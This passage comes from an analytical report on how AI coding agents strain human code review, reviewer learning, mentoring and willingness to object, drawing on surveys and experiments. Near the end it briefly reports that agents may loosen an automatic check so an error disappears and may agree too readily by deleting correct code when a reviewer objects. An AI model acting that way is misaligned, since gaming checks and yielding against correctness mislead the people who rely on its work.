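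An average over 655 firms can conceal firms where review collapsed, and it does not show how the extra reviewing was divided within each firm. The study also does not test whether rewarding output limited review. Review labour rose by 43%, but it might have risen by 60% if reviewing had counted for more in promotions. The study does show that, at the typical firm in the sample, such rewards were not strong enough to reduce review as the amount of code grew.

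### Why review capacity is hard to buy

A company can rent more servers the same day, but reviewers are harder to find because most reviewing depends on already knowing the code. In the November data, people familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. Some of that may be habit, since teams tend to ask whoever last worked on a file, but Bacchelli and Bird's survey suggests that reviewers unfamiliar with the code would be slower.

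When each reviewer knows only part of the code, queues are longer than the total number of reviewers would suggest. Suppose a team that can handle ten pull requests a day consists of two engineers who each know half of the code. Each can review five a day and receives four. The queueing formula gives a wait of 1/(5 − 4), or one day, twice as long as if all eight requests went into a shared queue. If a new project sends six of the eight to the same engineer, that engineer's queue grows without limit, even though the other has time to spare and the team as a whole can still review ten a day.

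Hiring adds review capacity slowly because new engineers have to learn the code before they can review it well. Until then they reduce capacity, since someone has to explain the system to them and read their changes with extra care. A company can use agents to double its code output in a month, but it cannot double the number of people who understand the code that quickly.

AI review is the obvious solution, and 79.1% of the firms had adopted tools for it, but people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments. The tools may have saved reviewers time by catching simple mistakes first. If so, the firms needed 43% more review labour even with that help.

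A longer-term difficulty is that engineers get to know code partly by writing it, and they now write less of it themselves. Reviewing can make up for some of this, but a company that plans to rely on its experienced reviewers should find out whether anyone is replacing them.

### The pressure to speed review up

Chen and Stratton used their model to project software output over the next five years. If reviewing continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off, for much the same reason as in Demirer and colleagues' model. If reviewing speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%.

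Both numbers come from five-year scenarios, and the field could change a lot in that time. Review is unlikely to stay at its current pace, since companies are already letting AI systems approve pull requests. In the scenario with faster review, a software company would get about 2.8 times as much output from the same coding tools.

Woodruff worries about what executives will do with the larger number. They can make review faster by asking for smaller changes, writing better tests, and buying tools that help people understand a change sooner. They can also let more changes through automatically, have one model approve another's work, or set a target for the time it takes to merge. Approval times fall in either case, so the two approaches look the same on a dashboard. But the projected gain depends on faster review, so a company that speeds up approval by no longer reading the changes has no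 reason to expect it.

The incentives could therefore cause harm later than critics suppose. When code first began to pile up, the typical firm in the sample put more people on review. That is expensive, and it leaves a visible delay in the middle of production, with a projected cost. A manager who removes the delay by cutting back on review could lead the company into the capability trap.

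## What happens to review under pressure

At the typical firm in Chen and Stratton's sample, engineers spent more of their time reviewing after the firm adopted coding agents. They could still have examined each change less well if changes became larger or harder to understand, so researchers have asked reviewers whether this happened.

### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues give the most detailed answers. They based the survey on themes from their interviews and emailed it between 29 July and 21 August 2026 to 28,130 people, chosen at random from those who had recently commented on the company's code. They received 2,590 usable responses, a response rate of 9%.

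Far fewer people answered the questions about how review has changed. Only developers who had worked before AI-written code appeared received these questions, and each saw a random selection of them, so most questions had between 242 and 322 answers. Because the selection was random, the smaller samples make the results less precise but do not bias them. With about 315 answers, a figure of 47% has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. The low response rate is a bigger concern, because people fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to reply.

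The table shows how often developers ran into various problems, compared with the time before AI-written code. The remaining respondents reported no change.

| Experience | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| A change was too large or touched too many files | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
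| The reviewer felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The reviewer spent extra time working out a poorly explained change | 42% | 25% |
| Code looked correct but was wrong in a way that was hard to notice | 40% | 26% |
| A change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| Code broke the project's conventions on style or architecture | 33% | 34% |
| The same kinds of mistakes appeared across pull requests | 24% | 32% |
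| The description did not give the context the reviewer needed | 20% | 47% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the ones for testing and conventions, where there was practically no change.

Reviewers are getting larger changes from authors who are less able to explain them, and they feel more hurried when reading them. The descriptions of the changes have improved, though, and missing tests are no more common than before. An agent can write a tidy description and a set of tests in seconds, and a hurried reviewer is likely to look at these first. But interviewees said that AI-written descriptions often left out the reason for a change, and that some of the tests checked nothing useful.

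These figures show a trend, but review has not collapsed. When the survey asked how often reviews currently fell short, 35% of developers said at least half the time, and 65% said sometimes or never.

The survey did not ask where the pressure to hurry came from, so the 42% can't be divided between metrics and review volume. Interviewees mentioned the number of reviews, colleagues waiting for an answer, team culture, and authors who push for a quick decision. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one said. Some also blamed leaders' expectations of how fast AI should make everyone.

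The study comes closest to linking productivity metrics with careless review in the case of the developer, quoted earlier, who had to merge three pull requests a week. This developer also reported spending between 11 and 20 hours a week reviewing 15 to 30 pull requests, so the target had drawn little, if any, effort away from checking. But Newman and colleagues had looked for people who commented on many pull requests, so a developer who had responded to the target by giving up reviewing would not have been in their sample.

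In the survey, 56% agreed that reviewing drained them more than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line". In the model of effort described earlier, this fatigue would lower an engineer's own motivation to check, whatever the company pays for.

All these answers depend on people's memory of how they worked a year or more ago. METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge the effect of AI on their own work, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate. The pattern across questions is harder to dismiss, because developers who simply resented AI would probably have complained about tests, descriptions and repeated mistakes too.

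### What reviewers look for now

In the survey's most encouraging result, 71% of developers said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. If tools catch misnamed variables, reviewers can spend their time considering whether the change should be made at all. One interviewee expected "much richer higher-level review" as a result.

Newman and colleagues think the shift is partly forced. A reviewer with too much to read may only have time to look at the overall design. Developers also said authors now discuss design with them less before submitting a change, so some of this design review is work that people used to do earlier. And 56% said they spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem, which could mean reviewers are more thoughtful or that more pull requests address the wrong one.

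Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (October 2026), a study of trust. They recruited participants mainly through open-source projects and LinkedIn. Each participant answered the same questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI, and ranked eight review activities by time spent. For AI-written changes, running the code ranked about one place higher on average, and checking tests and surrounding code ranked about half a place higher. Judging design and maintainability ranked half a place lower, and reading the description to understand the intent ranked one place lower.

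Part of the disagreement with the 71% is only apparent, because a reviewer who distrusts the description may still work hard to establish the intent from the code. The result on design is harder to reconcile. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that developers inside one company can rely on shared tools to catch small faults, while open-source maintainers often receive code from strangers and first have to find out whether it works.

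Of Rahman and colleagues' 239 respondents, 61% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one, and 11% said they require less. If time ran out while part of a human-written change was still uncertain, 19% said they would block it and 20% said they would approve it with a note about the uncertainty. For an AI-written change, 44% said they would block it and under 6% said they would approve it with a note.

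*Who Pays the Review Cost* found similar caution about changes that had already passed automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept such a change without further explanation if AI had written it, and only 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. Reviewers' caution did not vary with experience.

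Both surveys asked about the human-written change first and the AI-written one second, which encourages respondents to contrast the two. They also record what reviewers believe they do. Someone who says in a questionnaire that they would block a change they are unsure about may approve it on a Friday afternoon when its author is waiting.

### Why fluent errors are hard to catch

Reviewers slow down when they see clumsy names or a muddled structure, which suggest that the author was rushed or confused. AI-written code can be wrong without having these flaws.

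In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) build a causal theory from public discussion among software practitioners. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, used language models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and then worked out by hand how the claims fitted together, producing a diagram of 26 factors joined by 67 relationships. In this diagram, polished code reduces review depth, the attention a reviewer gives to a change, so the reviewer notices fewer problems. The reviewer also approves the change sooner, but only because they looked less closely. Suspicion of AI code has the opposite effect, making reviewers slower and more likely to find faults.

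The theory is a collection of arguments people make online, and Agarwal and colleagues offer it as hypotheses to test. Their sources include vendors promoting products and perhaps some AI-written posts. A relationship that hundreds of bloggers assert can still be false, but the theory is useful for separating things that people tend to lump together as "good review".

Another of the theory's mechanisms concerns the intent behind the code. Suppose an agent adds code that retries a failed payment three times. Even if the retry loop is flawless, whether it is correct depends on whether the payment company might already have charged the card before reporting a failure, and the reviewer can't tell that from the changed lines. An author who had thought about it could explain, but one of Newman and colleagues' interviewees heard only that "AI just did this and I left it like that". The reviewer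 then has to work out what the code should do before judging whether it does it. According to the theory, this makes reviewers slower, less effective even at full effort, and less willing to review.

Of the 158 practitioners who told Rahman and colleagues that AI-written changes are harder to approve, about 40% cited missing knowledge of the project as a reason, 30% cited unclear intent or understanding, and 29% cited code that looked right but was wrong.

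Passing tests can make matters worse. In the payment example, an agent that wrote the retry loop might also write a test that simulates a failure and confirms that the code tries again three times. The test would pass because it contains the same mistaken assumption as the code. Many reviewers seem to know this. When Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what most often convinces them that they have checked enough, 41% chose tests of the risky behaviour for human-written changes, but 24% did for AI-written ones. The share who chose their own reasoning through the critical cases rose from 29% to 55%. Reviewers still use tests to investigate, and they run or inspect them more often when AI wrote the change.

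Reviewers have also lost the time they used to save by reading a trusted colleague's code more quickly. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 53% of respondents said they sometimes verify difficult logic by trusting the author's reasoning, but only 15% would trust AI output because its tests pass. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees now gives every pull request the same scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code". Even reviewers who are as careful as before therefore need more time for each change, while having less time available.

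Better agents would leave fewer errors, but people are bad at finding things that are rarely there. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and the targets they look for are even rarer than those in the experiment. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

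One explanation for missed targets is that people who rarely find any come to expect none, and demand stronger evidence before reporting one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* gives more weight to wandering attention. Either could happen to a reviewer whose last thirty pull requests were fine.

Rarer errors are still an improvement overall. If half of 1,000 images contained a target, searchers would miss 35 of the 500 targets. If one in a hundred did, they would miss 3 of the 10. Targets became 50 times rarer, but the number missed fell only about twelvefold. If code review works similarly, fewer errors per change will get past review when the agent is more reliable, but reviewers will catch a smaller share of the errors it does make.

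Hurry is not the main cause of this effect. Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce it, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the seven helped. That method added short bursts of searches in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also caused more false alarms. Reviewers with plenty of time could therefore still miss rare faults.

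*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal across targets than when all targets earned the same, although rarity influenced people more than reward did. This gives some support to the idea that companies get less checking when they don't reward it, but also suggests that paying for caught errors would only partly solve the problem.

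Reviewing code differs from searching a picture for a known object because the reviewer is looking for a fault that nobody has described, and can run the code. Subtle errors are also not always rare. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 27% of developers said they came across code with hard-to-notice errors at least half the time. The prevalence effect seems most relevant to the occasional serious fault, such as a security hole in an otherwise sound change.

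### Longer reviews that feel shallower

In the data from 655 firms, reviews took longer and contained 39% more comments per change after the firms adopted agents. In the survey, almost half of developers said that their reviews more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted. Both can be true, because developers may now want more thorough reviews than they did before.

Suppose a reviewer used to spend 30 minutes on a typical change and thought that was enough. The typical change is now larger and its author can't explain it, so the reviewer thinks it deserves 50 minutes but spends 40. Logged review time has risen by a third, but the reviewer reports having cut corners. The numbers are invented, but two findings support the assumptions behind them. Most developers in the survey reported that oversized changes had become more frequent, and most of Rahman and colleagues' respondents require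 more evidence from AI-written code.

Agarwal and colleagues' theory leads to the same conclusion, because in it a heavier load increases the time people spend reviewing but reduces the attention each change gets. Chen and Stratton's estimates imply that reviewers spent about as much time per line as before, which would be enough only if each line were no harder to understand.

Averages could also hide uneven review. Suppose ten pull requests used to get two comments each. If five of them now get six comments each and the other five get none, the average has risen from two to three, even though half the changes get no comments. Interviewees described both close reading and approvals given as a formality, so some such split is likely, though nobody has measured its size.

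LeadDev's survey, which CodeRabbit sponsored, fits this account. Kerner reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Asked how well they understood the changes, 58% said they grasped the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Most respondents (68%) also said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, so dangerous changes may not get a careful reading. CodeRabbit sells a substitute for human review, so these doubts serve its interests, but the finding that manual review is still common does not.

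Agarwal and colleagues checked this self-reporting against data from public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for human-written ones. People apparently merged agents' work unread while it was new, then began to treat it like anyone else's. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, which followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more people are reviewing agents' work but each reviewer gradually becomes less strict.

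Even the GitHub result depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had assigned the task to the agent. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. GitHub's approval rules treat the person who assigned the task much like an author, which favours the second way of counting.

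The evidence suggests that reviewers as a group are working harder and that many still can't examine changes as well as they think necessary. That supports the part of the claim about strain. It gives little support to the idea that output metrics have drawn reviewers away from checking, because reviewers who had lost interest would not spend more hours on it or complain that it was too shallow.

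### The share of errors caught

Neither the firm data nor the survey measures the share of errors in a change that the reviewer catches, which is what matters most about a review. A company can count some of the errors that get through, but it doesn't know how many there were before review. If 40 errors reach users, reviewers may have caught 60 out of 100, or only 10 out of 50.

The same problem affects one of the more reassuring studies of AI-written code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with 2,275 human-written ones from popular Python projects, using data up to November 2025. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This could mean that the agents made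 few errors, that reviewers caught many, or that maintainers gave agents easier tasks. Each explanation has different implications for a company considering less review.

Most companies could not make even this comparison. Kerner reports that in LeadDev's survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 30% said they track AI token usage. Another 24% said their organisations track no code review metrics at all.

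Measuring *s* requires an experiment in which the researchers know where the errors are. In the most relevant one, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject short code revisions, some of them incorrect. They varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed it to a person or to AI. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, and the label had no statistically detectable effect.

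The result on complexity makes the growth in oversized changes look more serious, although large changes are not always complex. The result on labels casts doubt on reviewers' claims to be stricter with AI-written code. Reviewers may only think they are stricter, or they may be stricter with a long pull request whose author can't answer questions than with a short snippet labelled as AI-written. Rahman and colleagues also describe a smaller experiment by Tang and colleagues, in which 28 students validated and repaired AI-written code. The students who knew that AI had written it put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better. So the evidence on whether suspicion helps people catch errors is mixed.

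Other experiments have measured detection while changing something about the review itself. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues tested splitting a change into logical parts in *The effects of change-decomposition on code review* (2018). They counted both the defects reviewers found and the issues reviewers reported wrongly, which matters because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every error. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) had 29 professional developers review programs with and without the help of an automated review, and recorded their confidence separately from the issues they identified. Newman and colleagues cite it when warning that tools directing reviewers' attention may make them less able to find defects independently.

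None of these experiments varied how much people had to review or what they were paid for. To test the claim, researchers could give reviewers changes with planted errors, double the workload for a random half of them, and separately vary whether a bonus depends on changes approved or errors caught. If the busier reviewers missed more errors whichever bonus they were offered, the heavier workload would be the cause. If workload made little difference but reviewers paid per approval missed more errors, that would support the critics of productivity metrics, who currently lack such evidence.

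## How mentoring and objection weaken

An experiment with planted errors would measure a company's current reviewers. The skill of its reviewers in five years depends on what its junior engineers are learning now, and they learn much of that from colleagues who point out problems in their code.

### How engineers learn what to distrust

Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, interviewed ten senior software engineers and ten who had been in the job for a year or less. Few of the seniors said their judgement came from formal training. One said that engineers have to take down a live database once to know not to do it. Another had read a lot of other people's code and built a mental map of how the pieces connect and whom to ask about them. A third said that with enough experience you "can kind of tell when it feels off".

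All the seniors had mentored people, mostly through code review, design conversations, and debugging. One keeps review comments short and links to documentation. Another asks juniors why they chose an approach and what they expect to happen next, questions that are hard to answer about code they don't understand. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the term "implicit mentoring" for the unplanned guidance seniors give while discussing pull requests.

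Suppose a junior engineer wrote the payment retry code described earlier, and a senior asks whether the first attempt might already have charged the card. The junior looks it up, finds that it might have, and from then on is suspicious of any code that repeats a payment. The senior also learns that this junior didn't know about double charges and may need help with the next payment change.

### Where AI interrupts the exchange

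If an agent writes the retry code, the junior can paste the senior's question into the agent and send back whatever it produces. The code improves, but the junior may not have thought about double charges. One reviewer told Newman and colleagues that reviewing no longer built up engineers or shared knowledge: "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs."

Juniors often don't take their questions to a colleague at all. One of the juniors Feng and colleagues interviewed now messages teammates less, and likened AI to a smart person who knows everything. Another recalled that, at the end of their time together, a mentor suggested taking further questions to ChatGPT.

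When juniors take their questions to AI, seniors learn less about what juniors don't know. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work, conducted by an AI interviewer with people in many occupations. A medical student described asking an AI tool the questions they were "too nervous to ask in real life", and using it to check their assessment of a patient before presenting to the senior doctor. The senior doctor's job includes noticing and correcting uncertainty, but by then the student has removed most of the signs of it.

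AI's effect on how workers show uncertainty came up in about 30% of the interviews. In 93% of those, according to Van Nuenen and colleagues, people used AI in ways that hid their uncertainty or allowed it to disappear, though probably less deliberately than this description suggests. A language model did most of the classifying, and it labeled the issue as explicitly described by the worker in only 11% of these interviews. In the rest, the worker had described something such as turning to AI when stuck, which may or may not hide uncertainty from a colleague.

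Feng and colleagues also watched the ten juniors work, giving each one half an hour and an AI coding agent to repair a web application with three bugs and no error messages. Five of them fixed all three bugs, but half of the ten rated their understanding of the code at two out of five, and nobody rated it at five. After the task, their average confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 on a five-point scale.

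Five other seniors then read what the juniors had typed to the agent. One saw a junior ask a simple question about a function and guessed that the junior felt overwhelmed by the code. Another noticed that a junior kept asking for new fixes without reading the previous ones. A reviewer who saw only the finished pull request would have had much less evidence of how the juniors were working.

### Less like mentoring

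In the largest survey on this question, by Newman and colleagues, 62% of 322 developers who had reviewed code before AI agreed that their exchanges with code authors now felt less like opportunities for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Half said code review had become less valuable for learning new ways to write code, while 28% disagreed.

Respondents were divided on whether review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing, which is too close to show a change in either direction. One interviewee called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product" and was reluctant to automate it for that reason. Another said there were now so many pull requests that people no longer had time to read the code and learn from it.

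Together, these answers suggest that reviewers can still learn about the product from a pull request, but that they teach its author less. That matters for the supply of future reviewers, because juniors only benefit from a senior's understanding of the product if the senior passes it on.

The 62% measures how reviewing feels to the reviewer, though, and the survey did not test what authors learned. If juniors were learning much less from review, reviewers should be seeing the same mistakes more often. But repeated mistakes had, if anything, become rarer, and how often reviewers had to repeat their feedback had not clearly changed. AI tools may be removing repeated mistakes before a reviewer sees them, in which case juniors could be learning less without anybody noticing.

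Rosenthal and Iqbal (2026), in *Beyond the Org Chart*, heard similar concerns from a wider group. They interviewed 24 people who work on products at a large technology firm about how AI had changed their work, teams and professional relationships. Collaboration between peers had become smoother in some ways, but Rosenthal and Iqbal concluded that AI was endangering the feedback people get from their professional networks and their opportunities to lead and mentor. They treat mentoring as invisible work and propose that companies make it more visible.

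Both changes could have the same cause. If AI lets someone do part of a colleague's job, they have fewer reasons to interrupt that colleague, which makes working together easier but also removes occasions for advice. The study's 24 interviews, all at one firm and with no comparison group, can show that people noticed a change but not how large or common it is.

### An experiment on learning with AI

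In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts behind Trio, reading code and debugging.

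Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports in its summary that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. If AI had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

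The largest gap was on the debugging questions, which are the closest of the three question types to what a reviewer does. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. They think the group without AI got better at debugging because its members ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used it.

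| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly debug or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
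| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as the people without AI, and finished a little sooner. Those who kept asking the assistant to find and fix their problems scored lowest, and an author who passes a reviewer's comments to an agent is doing much the same thing. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners.

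The experiment has other limits. Participants took the quiz within minutes, so it did not test what they remembered a month later. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and only answered questions. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which require less thought from the user. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

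More importantly, the comparison group worked alone. The experiment shows that people learned less with AI than by struggling through the tasks themselves, but it can't show whether they would have learned more from a senior colleague.

### A patient first mentor

Without AI, many juniors would have only a busy senior to turn to, or nobody. One junior in Feng and colleagues' study said that the seniors on the team usually didn't have time to review code thoroughly. At an earlier internship, the same person had taken a mentor's remarks as a hint to stop asking so many questions. A senior who had once faced complaints for bothering more experienced engineers too much said that AI had taken over much of the role those engineers had played.

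AI has some advantages as a teacher. It is available at any hour, and a junior can ask it the same thing five times without embarrassment. One junior used to learn from introductory video courses and now asks AI for a very small example to experiment with. Another works in finance without having studied it, and uses AI to learn the background.

An experiment also supports this. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and still scored 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who had used AI mainly as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

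This result is fairly compatible with Shen and Tamkin's, though it looks like the opposite. Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, while half of the developers whose recordings Shen and Tamkin classified relied on it to write or repair their code. In both studies, the people who asked for explanations did better. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reviewed many such experiments and found effects on unaided ability ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive. In one, with about a thousand high-school students, an ordinary AI tutor lowered later exam scores by 17%, while a version that gave hints instead of answers did no detectable harm. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

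The case for AI as a first mentor also assumes that seniors and juniors will use the time it saves for harder questions. Some do, including one junior who now talks to colleagues more about design problems that have no right answer. Another said AI can't be expected to know the reason for a decision when that reason is in someone's head. But the survey by Newman and colleagues gives little sign that this is usual, since reviewing felt less like mentoring and authors discussed design less in advance.

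A junior also has to recognise which questions are hard. Two people Feng and colleagues interviewed said they lacked the knowledge to judge whether AI's code followed good practice, so they asked it to explain its choices and accepted the explanations that seemed logical. One senior gave the example of an engineer telling an agent to fix an error that an automatic check has reported. The agent may loosen the check so that the error no longer appears. Its explanation could sound reasonable to someone who doesn't know why the check was strict.

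### Metrics, convenience and hiring

Productivity metrics can't fully explain any loss of mentoring. Shen and Tamkin paid every participant $150 regardless of output, and those with AI still learned less. Participants were under some pressure because they had been told to work as fast as possible, but much of AI's appeal is that it makes a task easier. The medical student was avoiding embarrassment, and would have been just as tempted to do so in a hospital that didn't measure productivity.

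Metrics could make this worse because, as in the capability trap, the drawbacks of training come before the benefits. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that when juniors do some of their work without AI, the quality of current output falls. Such practice will therefore score worse on any measure of current output, even one that accounts for quality.

Time pressure seems to affect how juniors work. Four of the ten participants in the debugging task said they would not have used AI if they had had much more time. Their pressure came from a half-hour limit, though, while at work it could come from a production target, a customer's deadline or a long queue of pull requests. No study has compared mentoring before and after a company introduced an output metric. The evidence that metrics reduce mentoring is therefore weaker than the evidence that mentoring has declined.

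There may also be fewer people to mentor. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines American payroll data up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap seems to come mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

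Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before many people used generative AI. They also found that employment grew among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice and mentorship. If AI is causing both trends, companies are keeping people who already have that knowledge while hiring fewer people who would need to learn it.

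The causes call for different remedies. Suppose a company hires ten junior engineers a year, and five of them eventually become reviewers whom colleagues trust. If it hires only eight and the same proportion succeed, it gets four. It also gets four if it hires ten but fewer of them learn what they need. Giving seniors credit for mentoring might help if juniors are learning less, but would do little if the company is hiring fewer of them.

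### Why people keep quiet

An engineer who knows a change is wrong may still let it through. Objecting takes some willingness to annoy a colleague or delay a project, so engineers can come to object less often even when they are as skilled as ever.

Researchers had studied such silence for decades before coding agents existed. In 2000 Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described "organisational silence", in which employees come to share the belief that raising problems is pointless or dangerous. Three years later, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees. Of these, 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They most often feared that others would see them as negative or troublemakers.

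In a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, published in 1999, Amy Edmondson found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors. Psychological safety is a shared belief within a team that its members can take risks with each other, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. In an earlier study of hospital units, she found more recorded drug errors in the units with better leadership, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. A manager who judged teams by the number of problems they raised could easily punish the healthiest ones.

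*AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) draws on later work to add that employees need to believe their managers will respond. Companies can now use AI to gather and sort employees' concerns, which may bring more problems to a manager's attention. But an employee who talks to a manager in person can see that somebody is listening, and it is still unclear whether an AI system can replace that.

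This research makes it plausible that pressure to use AI would discourage objections to its output. Someone who says an agent's work isn't ready may delay a colleague who needs the merge, contradict a director who has promised faster delivery, and seem to be resisting the new tools. They may also be wrong. If they keep quiet and the code fails, people will probably blame whoever submitted it.

### AI mandates and the cost of objecting

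Pressure to use AI is common. Sixteen of the 20 engineers in the study by Feng and colleagues said their companies encouraged it with incentives, and three had to use particular tools regularly. Six described a subtle loss of control over their own work because company leaders told them to use AI and nobody presented it as a choice. The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* had set a public target of doubling its output.

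A few employers have attached consequences to AI use. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had told engineers to sign up for AI coding tools within the week, then dismissed some who had no good reason for not doing so. He admitted that this was heavy-handed and some staff disliked it, but thought it had made his expectations clear. Meta's appraisals and Amazon's token rankings also gave employees reasons to use AI.

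The employers dispute some of this. Meta denies that AI use helped decide whom it laid off, and Amazon told engineers in its October memo that finding no benefit from AI was not a failing. An engineer on good terms with their manager might take the memo as permission to say that AI doesn't help, but others may decide it is easier to use the tool.

All these cases concern people who used too little AI, and none shows a company punishing someone for saying that AI output wasn't ready. An engineer can use agents all day and still block a bad pull request, and a record of heavy use may even protect them from being accused of resisting AI. The closest case is the engineer in the LeadDev account, whose score of zero for the sprint may or may not have affected her appraisal.

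Appraisal can also make people warier of AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a field experiment in which workers on an online labour marketplace competed for contract extensions. They relied less on AI when an evaluator could see them using it, and their work suffered. They feared that following its advice would make them look unsure of their own judgement. In a workplace like that, objecting to AI output could improve someone's reputation.

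There is little evidence on how AI mandates affect objection. Nobody seems to have counted how often engineers object before and after a company introduces a mandate, and doing so would be difficult because an engineer who decides not to object leaves no record. It is reasonable to suspect that mandates make objecting riskier, but that suspicion rests on general research about silence and a few employees' accounts.

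### Objecting to an author who has no answer

Another difficulty has better evidence and does not depend on anyone's fear. A reviewer who objects to a pull request usually gives a reason, the author defends the change or gives way, and the team ends up with a better idea of what the code should do. But many of the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues found that authors could defend their changes less often than before.

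When the author can't defend a change, the reviewer has to work out both sides of the argument. One interviewee described trying to coach an author's agent through a correction it never made, and complained that reviewers now had more responsibility while there was "zero responsibility on the authors". A reviewer who expects that much work may approve a doubtful change just to be finished with it.

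But some objections have become easier to make. In the survey, 31% of developers said that authors now took comments on their code less personally, and only 12% disagreed. Authors may feel less attached to code they didn't write, and a reviewer who uses AI can blame it for the criticism. One reviewer said, "It's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me". The survey also found that 31% of developers thought authors ignored their comments less often than before, while 24% thought they did so more often.

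An agent will usually make the change a reviewer asks for, which helps if the reviewer is right. But one of the seniors interviewed by Feng and colleagues warned that current models tend to agree too readily. In the payment example, an author who understood the code might reply that the retries are safe because the payment company recognises and rejects duplicate charges. An agent might just delete the retries. The reviewer would then not find out that the objection was mistaken, and customers would have to re-enter their cards whenever a payment failed.

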